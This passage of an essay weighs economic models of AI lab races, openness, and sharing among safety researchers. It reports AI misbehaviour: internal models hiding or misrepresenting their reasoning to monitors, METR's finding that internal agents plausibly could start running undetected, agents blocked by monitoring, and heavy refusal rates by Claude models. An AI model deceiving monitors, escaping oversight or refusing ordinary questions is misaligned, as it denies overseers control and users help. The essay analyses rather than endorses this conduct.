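- Earning the money a month later costs 0.25 per cent.
- Arriving a month after the others lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times the lab's expected earnings, so this costs another 2.5 per cent.

The lab's own system produces only a third of the total hazard, so its delay removes only a third of what a delay by all three would remove. The value of a month must therefore be at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, before the lab will accept the delay. For N labs, the condition is

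V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is now the value of a month, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. Gan uses three labs, r = 0.0025, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. With this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the labs count the whole reduction in hazard. The only remaining cost is waiting longer for the money, so a month of delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 per cent. For a racing lab, V would have to be 33 times as high.

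The results are as follows:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the best common rule, labs do almost no capability research at first, while computing power keeps growing and safety researchers keep learning. If only one lab adopts the same slow pace, the other two still put 35 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 57 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, would not slow the race in this model because it lets each lab choose its speed.

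Gan also finds, as Lee and Wilde did, that more competitors make labs race harder. With two labs, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the risk is 53 per cent. With four or five, each puts in the maximum of 95 per cent, and the risk is 81 per cent.

The calibration is illustrative, so the model cannot predict how fast real labs will go. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, and a racing lab accepts a month of delay for a 1.7 per cent reduction in hazard. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, although these do not assume a takeoff at full speed. If the risk at full speed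 is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes labs put half their computing power into research, as Gan assumed.

### What labs do when safety research improves

The most important result for safety researchers may be that, in the model, racing labs speed up when safety research improves. If published findings make each month of safety work more productive, the same pace becomes less dangerous. But a month of delay then also removes less of the remaining danger, so labs have less reason to wait.

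| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old pace | Capability research after they respond | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When the labs speed up, they lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. If productivity improves by 25 per cent, for example, the risk falls by nine percentage points rather than the 12 it would have fallen at the old pace. The labs also finish in about 17 months rather than 18, according to the model's formula for the length of the takeoff.

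The loss comes from labs deciding to take more risk, and it would occur even if the safety findings contained nothing useful for capability research. At least two-thirds of the gain remains, so the result is no argument for withholding safety research. But anyone who assumes that labs keep their old speed will probably overestimate the benefit of a safety finding.

The real loss could be larger or smaller. Gan fixes the share of computing power for safety research at 5 per cent, so the labs cannot cut or increase it in response. A lab that had to meet an outside safety standard might use better methods to meet it with fewer resources.

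In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one way safety progress can help labs avoid racing. In their model, two firms develop AI while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed pace, a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by moving no faster than safety knowledge does.

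Suppose that racing makes a firm's own profits grow by α a year and that its rival's racing reduces them by β a year. If the hazard is the same at every point beyond the safe level, firms that start level at that point can agree to pace themselves only if the hazard is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

The lower limit is the growth in profits that the firms give up together by going slower. If α is 10 per cent, β is 6 per cent and safety moves at half of top speed (g = 0.5), this limit is 2 per cent a year. The upper limit is (1 − g) × α, or 5 per cent a year in this example. Above it, even a firm whose rival always races would do better to slow down for a while. Between the two limits, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

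If safety advances at three-quarters of top speed instead, the lower limit falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The firms now give up less by pacing, so they can sustain it at lower levels of risk. They speed up here as well, but only as far as safety knowledge allows, whereas Gan's labs take on extra risk by speeding up to win. Better safety research is therefore more valuable if labs have some way to hold one another to a safe pace.

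### When everyone publishes, and when only one side does

Bostrom argues that openness makes a race closer, but in Gan's model complete openness slows it down. Gan imagines that all three labs publish their capability findings immediately, so they always have the same capability. If one lab delays its research enough to hold back the shared frontier by a month, all three arrive a month later. The lab's chance of winning doesn't change and the whole industry's hazard falls, so the lab accepts the delay if V is at least 0.25 per cent, the same threshold as under a common rule.

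Labs slow down because research no longer gives them an advantage. This is almost the reverse of the 2011 forum argument, which held that openness would help well-meaning developers get ahead. The slowdown also requires every lab to publish its capability findings. Publishing only safety findings would not end the race, because labs could still get ahead with secret capability research.

If an open safety group publishes everything while the three labs keep their own findings secret, all three labs can read the group's papers, so the papers give none of them a lead. Each lab can still get ahead by doing more secret research. It still loses 2.75 per cent by delaying a month, and still requires 8.3 per cent before it will wait. The safety group's openness therefore does not slow the race, though the group's findings may still make the race less dangerous.

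The outcome is similar if one of the three labs publishes and the other two do not. The open lab gives up its chance to get ahead, but the other two still have a prize to race for and can now use its findings.

Complete openness would be hard to maintain for the same reason. With Gan's numbers, a lab that withheld enough research to arrive a month before the others would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 35 per cent. Gan acknowledges that real publications come out late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

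Bostrom is concerned with this less complete kind of openness. Developers share most of what they know, so they are close together in the race, but one of them can still win by adding the last idea or using more computing power. Harris and Vickers found that competitors try hardest under these conditions. Partial openness about capability could therefore be more dangerous than secrecy or complete openness, although Gan does not calculate this case.

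*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper on technology races, finds that a leader can sometimes avoid a race for a dangerous technology by sharing other technical discoveries with a rival that is behind, if the rival agrees not to pursue the dangerous one. A leader that has already published those discoveries can't offer them in exchange.

### Hidden capabilities

Labs can keep a model to themselves for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens if firms see each other's progress only after such a delay. A firm that has promised to advance no faster than safety does can then race in secret. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, the firm can build a lead worth three months of top-speed research before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't catch up if the first firm keeps racing.

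Firms won't pace themselves when the risk is low, even if the delay is short, but they can when the risk is high enough, however long the delay is. At risk levels in between, pacing lasts only if the delay is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has begun to do.

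Such evaluators could reveal how capable a lab's models are without revealing how the lab built them. This avoids helping followers catch up, but it could show them that they are close behind. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing this makes followers take more risks. Teams in that model choose their level of safety once, so knowing a rival's position can only help them decide how much risk to take. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so each can go slowly as long as it sees the other doing the same.

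## Does the open side have the people, computing power and models to keep up?

The race models' results depend heavily on how big each side is. In the key-ideas example, an open pool facing a company ten times its size could not expect to finish first, however little the company learned from it. The available counts are rough, but they suggest that real safety groups face a size gap about that large.

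### People, money and papers

About 600 people at 68 organisations worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI risk. That number had doubled in three years. About 500 more people worked on AI governance and policy. The count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name. The careers charity 80,000 Hours includes academics and lab staff, and estimates that several thousand people work on major risks from AI.

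Nobody seems to have counted capability researchers in the same way. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, in the same encyclopedia, puts Google DeepMind's staff at 3,000 to 4,000 in 2024. Many of them are not researchers and some work on safety, but DeepMind is only one lab. Ten capability researchers for every safety researcher is probably a cautious guess.

The gap in money is wider. The encyclopedia Longterm Wiki estimates that safety research gets $150 million to $400 million a year. It estimates Google DeepMind's 2025 budget at $8 billion to $12 billion, or 20 to 80 times the whole safety field's funding. That comparison is more believable than the encyclopedia's claim that capability research gets 10,000 times as much as safety research, which can't be right because it would be at least $1.5 trillion a year.

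Safety funding could grow quickly. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* cites an estimate that $25 billion to $70 billion of the company's value could reach donors who might fund safety work. The estimate assumed a much lower valuation than Anthropic had when it went public in November 2026. But some of the pledges may not be binding, and new funding would take time to produce research, because newcomers need supervision and the field is short of senior people. Open safety research would also depend on the success of Anthropic, a closed lab.

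Safety research also makes up a small share of AI papers. The estimates given earlier range from 2 per cent or less of all AI papers to about 15 per cent of those from leading companies.

Computing power is harder to compare. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that labs report how they divide their computing power. It warned that safety research usually needs much less than training a frontier model does, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. So a lab that gives safety research a small share of its computing power isn't necessarily neglecting it. For the same reason, an outside group can do some useful safety research on a few rented chips.

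### Safety researchers inside the labs

Some safety researchers work for the closed side. The 2025 count places about 90 of the technical researchers, roughly one in seven, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. This is probably too low, because it lists 40 people at Anthropic, while the company says that hundreds of its staff work to guard against the risks of AI, though that figure presumably includes people who block misuse and protect the company's systems. Companies also wrote about a third of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues collected.

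Whether a lab's safety staff count as part of the open side depends on what getting ahead means. They work for a rival if outsiders want to build advanced AI first, but they share the outsiders' goal if the aim is to have safety knowledge ready in time. They are often the best placed to pursue that goal, because they can test the newest models and change how the lab trains them.

The AI companies' secrecy may hold the field back less than it seems to. Suppose 500 outside researchers publish everything, and five labs each have 100 safety researchers who publish half of what they find. An outsider can use the equivalent of 750 people's work. A safety researcher at one of the labs can use the equivalent of 800, because they also see their own lab's unpublished findings. On these numbers, insiders have only slightly more ideas to draw on, and their main advantage is access to better models.

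### Models that only the labs can use

Labs now use their own models for much of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

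OpenAI's researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the rise may come from better delegation. Success also varied by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

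In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

It is less certain how much faster this makes a lab. Anthropic reported that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, made its staff four times as productive on average, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds.

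METR (2026) put little weight on a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR later tried to measure the effect on results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but the study was not a controlled experiment.

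In the key-ideas model, doubling a lab's speed would help it as much as doubling its research staff. This would give the lab an advantage over outsiders only if the outsiders' own AI models help them less.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to Mills's (2026) Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which is based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The companies have struggled to make such models safe enough to release, and some staff want to keep future ones inside the companies permanently.

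Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the models best at coding or research for their own use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten people mentioned a shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One argued that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.

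In ten interviews, participants also raised the counterargument that labs need revenue and investors and so can't afford to hold back their best products. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The later Axios report suggests the participants' expectation was sound, although the labs' difficulty in making the models safe seems to matter more than most of them predicted.

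### Do outsiders get the same help a few months later?

If labs release each model some months after they start using it, outside safety researchers get the same help late. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the help improves. Suppose a lab has each model six months before the public, and AI's effect on research speed doubles every year. When public models double an outsider's speed, the lab's models multiply its own speed by 2.8. The lab is then 41 per cent faster than it would be with public models, which matters less than having ten times as many people. If the effect doubles every three months instead, the same delay makes the lab four times as fast as it would be with public models.

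The delay does more harm to safety research when researchers need to study the new model itself. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't test a remedy on those models until they are released, so they have to wait or hope that a weaker model behaves similarly.

Price is another obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the company's customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Giving each of the 600 technical safety researchers the same amount would cost $360 million a year, close to the top estimate for the field's entire funding. A lab pays only what it costs to run its models, while outsiders usually pay the full customer price.

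OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT. That should help with reading, coding and small experiments, but it is unlikely to amount to anything close to $2,400 a day for each researcher.

One person told Field and colleagues that labs would stop releasing their best models or sell only weaker versions. If so, outsiders would fall further behind, and might never get the models that labs' safety teams had used a year earlier. Keeping models internal would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also shut out many of the people who look for faults in the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

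### AI agents as safety researchers

Agents can do both safety research and capability research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives this as one reason to build an automated researcher, but says that safety may not keep pace.

The best result so far comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The failures were in small open models that university groups can also run, so outsiders who can pay for the agents could try the same thing.

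Each of these failures had a score, so the agents could check their own progress. In much of safety research, somebody first has to decide which failures matter and whether a better score means the problem is gone or the model has learned to hide it.

Models are much worse than people at judging safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent, so it may have done little better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent.

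Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and a third scored below it. The test's labels are experts' opinions about which proposal would have worked, and they may sometimes be wrong. Still, the results give no sign that the models' judgement is improving along with their other abilities.

AI agents' poor judgement limits how much they can speed up a field. Suppose safety researchers spend half their time choosing ideas and checking results, and capability researchers spend a fifth of theirs on this. If agents did everything else instantly, safety research would become twice as fast and capability research five times as fast, so capability research would pull ahead even though both sides had the same agents.

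Even in capability research, people at OpenAI complained about agents' judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an agent had helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents get better at judging research in general, safety researchers could gain more than capability researchers, because they have more of that judging left to automate.

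### Can many people share the work?

Sharing and extra staff both help less if safety work is hard to divide, a possibility that Bostrom raised. One person can test a model for deception while another tests it for bias. But if the field first needs a theory of what counts as deception in a model, and each step depends on the one before, a hundred people may not finish it much sooner than ten.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and people can divide the rest perfectly, then n people go faster than one person by a factor of

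1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose 10 per cent of safety work has to happen in sequence, but only 2 per cent of capability work. These shares are invented. The gains in speed over a single researcher are then as follows:

| Researchers | Safety work | Capability work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 times | 14.5 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 33.6 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 47.7 times |

If five safety teams of 20 pool their work, each becomes only a third faster, whereas under the key-ideas model each would become five times as fast. But the open side loses little by being small. A hundred people do safety research 93 per cent as fast as a thousand, so a lab can't get far ahead in safety by hiring. No number of people can do the work more than ten times as fast as one person, so starting early would matter more than openness or size.

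Nobody has measured these shares. Anthropic's agents reduced ten failures, which shows that people or agents can divide at least some safety work once somebody has defined the problems. Finding and defining new problems may be harder to divide. Extra copies of an agent would not shorten a sequence of steps, but agents would shorten it if they completed each step faster than people do. If they worked three times as fast on those steps, the limit in the example would rise from ten times to 30 times.

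### More papers than people can read

Agents also make papers easier to write, and readers may not keep up. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In the announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap and said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

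These figures cover physics, mathematics and other subjects as well as AI, and nobody seems to have counted the safety papers separately, but the same pressure probably applies to them. A safety team that can carefully read 40 papers a month would cover two-fifths of the field's work if the field published 100 a month, but only a fifth if it published 200. The team would lose little if the extra papers were poor and it could tell which ones they were, but that takes the kind of judgement that models lack.

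Having too many papers to read probably hurts small groups more than frontier labs. A lab has more people to read them, and can have AI agents test a hundred published methods and keep the few that work. That makes it harder for open teams to make better use of one another's work than the labs do.

Checking takes time even when the work is good. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Flaws in a safety test can be harder to establish than a sign error in a proof, which is definite once somebody finds it, and a flawed test can keep producing reassuring scores for years.

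The limit on submissions will rarely affect someone who writes a few long papers a year. It is a bigger problem for people who want to share early, in many small pieces, as proposed in the forum argument. They can post on forums and their own websites instead, but their work is then easier to miss.

### Evidence that outsiders never see

Outside researchers would lack some of the most important evidence even if they read every paper. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

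METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside researcher who read only the public version could therefore have reasoned well and still trusted the monitoring too much. Even with the extra evidence, METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

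The November assessment of research speed had the same problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on removed material, but readers cannot check those conclusions. This matters for safety because the pace of a lab's research determines how long everyone else has to prepare.

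Some evidence exists only because labs operate on such a large scale. According to 凤凰网, in August 2026 Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its own agents, of which its monitoring system had blocked roughly 20,000, or about 0.002 per cent. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks and sends the 50 most serious to people. A university group could publish a better method for finding dangerous actions, but it would have no comparable records to test the method on.

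Outsiders can make good use of such evidence when a lab provides it. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, a conclusion that a researcher with only public models could not have established.

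## Can safety researchers share with one another without sharing with everyone?

Anthropic showed METR evidence that it would not show the public. Safety researchers could likewise share findings within a trusted group and keep them from everyone else. If this worked, the group would get most of the benefit of pooling ideas, and little would reach a closed rival. Economists have studied similar groups of companies that do some of their research together and then compete for the same customers.

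### When rivals plan research together

In the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, two firms sell the same product, and research makes it cheaper to produce. If the firms do amounts x₁ and x₂ of research, the first firm's cost of making one unit is

A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost without any research, and β is the fraction of each firm's research that also helps the other. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell.

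One firm's research affects the other in two ways. It lowers the other's costs, which helps it sell more, but it also makes the first firm a cheaper competitor, which takes sales away. An extra unit of research by one firm changes the other's sales by

(2β − 1) / 3b

where b is how much the price falls for each extra unit sold. The other firm gains if β is above one half and loses if it is below.

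Firms that plan separately ignore this effect, while firms that plan their research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, take it into account. They therefore do more research than separate firms when β is above one half, and less when it is below. If research costs each firm γx²/2, and a is the price at which nobody would buy, each firm's research is

(a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)) if they plan separately

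(a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²) if they plan jointly

The second formula has 1 + β wherever the first has 2 − β, and these are equal when β is one half.

The table below uses invented values (a is $190, A is $100, b is 1 and γ is 2). The table measures a firm's research by how many dollars it cuts from that firm's own cost per unit.

| β | Each firm's research, planned separately | Each firm's research, planned jointly | Total fall in unit cost, separately | Total fall in unit cost, jointly |
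|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $23.70 | $14.30 | $28.40 | $17.10 |
| 0.5 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 0.8 | $15.80 | $28.10 | $28.40 | $50.60 |
| 1 | $12.90 | $36.00 | $25.70 | $72.00 |

Sharing findings can slow progress if the members of a group don't also plan their research together. Suppose two firms with a β of 0.5 agree to share all their findings, which raises β to 1, but each still decides how much research to do. Each now relies on the other's work, and their costs fall by $25.70 instead of the $30 they would have fallen without the agreement. If the firms also plan their research jointly, costs fall by $72. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* reports the same pattern in the wider literature: a joint venture produces the most usable research when its members commit to funding it together, and the least when each decides alone how much to contribute. Safety researchers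 who share findings but don't plan together could therefore produce fewer findings than if they had shared less.

### How far this applies to safety

In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that β should be higher for general research than for work on a specific product, and higher for partners than for outsiders. Much safety research is general. A method for detecting deception in one language model will often work on another, so β between two frontier labs could well be above one half.

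The threshold of one half may also be too strict for safety research. In the model, a firm's research can hurt a rival only by taking the rival's customers, and can help only by lowering the rival's costs. But an accident at one AI lab could hurt all of them, so a lab benefits when a rival prevents accidents, even with a method that no other lab can use. Joint planning should therefore increase the amount of this kind of research at any β. The original threshold fits safety work that also wins customers, such as reducing needless refusals.

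In other respects the model is a poor guide. It has two equal firms and no uncertainty about whether research will succeed. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extended it to firms of different sizes, but neither version fits a university group that sells nothing.

The model also includes only one kind of research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a later model in which firms do both joint and private research, and what partners share also helps their private research. If the partners are frontier labs, that private research is largely about capability. A trusted group that includes them may speed up capability research at the companies best able to use its findings, even if it keeps those findings from the public.

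### What happened at SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese companies, so in 1987 they formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve manufacturing methods. It spent about $200 million a year, and the US Department of Defense paid nearly half.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested whether joining the consortium led companies to do more research. Membership could have increased their research by committing them to work that benefits the whole industry, or reduced it by saving them from repeating one another's experiments. The paper compared research spending, as a share of sales, at 71 chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Membership reduced that share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, relative to companies that never joined. The reduction came to roughly $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of what members would otherwise have spent.

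Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were getting the same knowledge for less money. The spending figures are consistent with this, but they cannot show that the knowledge was the same, and estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to settle the question. The sample also included only six of the 14 members, because it left out companies such as IBM whose main business was not chips.

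Flamm and Wang object that we can't tell from a fall in spending why companies cooperated, since companies that plan jointly also do less research when β is low. They add that shared research can lead to more private research. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before a $50 million project that would bring in $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither goes ahead. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a $20 million profit.

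If a safety consortium had the same effect as SEMATECH, labs would spend less on safety and might know just as much. That would be good if the savings came from cutting needless duplicate work, but bad if each lab stopped running its own tests because another lab had already run them, or if the savings went into capability research.

SEMATECH's members had to pay 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow argue that if the purpose was to share research, the consortium needed a minimum, because otherwise each company would pay almost nothing and use what the others paid for. But the minimum was a heavy burden for small companies, and some said they could not afford to join.

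More than half of the consortium's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for six to 30 months. Several executives said the consortium's technology spread most easily from person to person, which supports the idea that a group can pass on know-how its papers leave out.

At first, SEMATECH let only its members license its findings for the first two years, after which any American company could license them for a nominal fee. Equipment makers that had developed a machine with its help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped both rules, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. Outsiders probably got some benefit anyway. Flamm and Wang cite a study by John Horrigan in which non-members also seemed to gain somewhat when SEMATECH announced technical results.

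The consortium turned away foreign-owned companies in 1988, then began working with some of them in 1995. Its members kept paying after the government stopped in 1996, which suggests they thought it was worth the money.

### What AI companies share with one another

The closest thing to a SEMATECH for AI safety is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts to member companies. It covers three kinds:

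- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control

Recipients may use the information only for purposes related to safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), these include designing tests, improving safeguards and doing safety research. For example, a lab may train its model to resist a jailbreak it has heard about from a competitor. The limit seems harder to enforce for news of a dangerous capability, since an engineer who learns that a rival's model can do something can't forget it when planning the next training run. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly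 this problem*, a forum comment, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore do not know what happens to a member that breaks it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used shared information to write guidance and build test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. It says sharing has made members' models safer, but gives no figures or examples that would let outsiders judge how much.

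This is mostly the kind of information security teams exchange about attackers. None of the three categories clearly covers a new way to train a model to be honest, or a failed attempt at one. The agreement also does not commit members to joint research, which is what makes cooperation productive in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of their outer safeguards to allow this, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of whether models make things up, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

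Each lab had to give the other access to its models and accept the publication of unflattering results. The exercise revealed little about how either lab trains its models, because testing a model only requires using it. But it covered models that were already on sale, while labs' own staff now worry about the unreleased ones. Neither company committed to repeating the exercise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a different membership. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, while Amazon and Microsoft did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

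1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

Information in this system moves upwards inside each company, from engineers to directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could exchange findings at these meetings, but Mascellino reports no duty to do so. Trump called the accord morally binding, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord also leaves each lab free to go as fast as it likes, as explained in the discussion of races.

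### Other ways to limit the audience

SEMATECH's two-year rule suggests one design, sharing a finding with the group at once and with everyone else later. Against a company that copies instantly, publishing six months late would help an open pool as much as the six-month copying delay did in the earlier race. That delay was a real help against a company of 40 but would help very little against one of 1,000. If the finding prevents accidents, every lab outside the group would also go without it for those six months.

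A second design sorts findings by how much harm they could do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information. These are meant to let others check a safety claim even when its author can't publish everything behind it. In a hypothetical case, a lab that has found a way around its own monitoring might publish that it did so and how often the method worked, give the method to approved reviewers, and keep the details of its security systems to itself.

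Having several levels of disclosure is more flexible than a yes-or-no rule, but somebody still has to choose the level. If the author chooses, they may claim that an embarrassing result is too dangerous to publish. If a committee chooses, its members have to see the finding first and recognise what it might lead to, and critics of publishing say nobody can reliably recognise that. The proposal also treats adoption as a coordination problem, since a lab that discloses more than its rivals may suffer for it.

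Some safety researchers have suggested private research spaces, where people outside the labs could read one or more labs' unpublished research without becoming employees or taking instructions. In return, they would sign agreements not to publish, pass on secrets or join competitors. The labs would gain researchers for little more than the cost of the legal work and computer systems, and outsiders would stop repeating experiments a lab had already done.

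It is unclear who would join. Doctoral students and academics need to publish, so the scheme would mainly suit independent researchers, who are few. One person who proposed something similar admitted that it did not seem to solve a problem that any of the researchers they contacted had. In a more ambitious version, a trusted central body would collect everyone's important ideas and pass each to the people who could use it. That body would have to judge half-formed ideas across the whole field, and researchers who doubted its judgement would have little reason to send it their ideas.

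Private channels between labs may be more practical. The forum comment about the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a lab's lawyers and press officers might let staff share worrying research with other labs even if they would not let them publish it, because private sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. This would help labs share evidence of their own failures, which they have the least incentive to publish, but university groups would still see none of the shared research.

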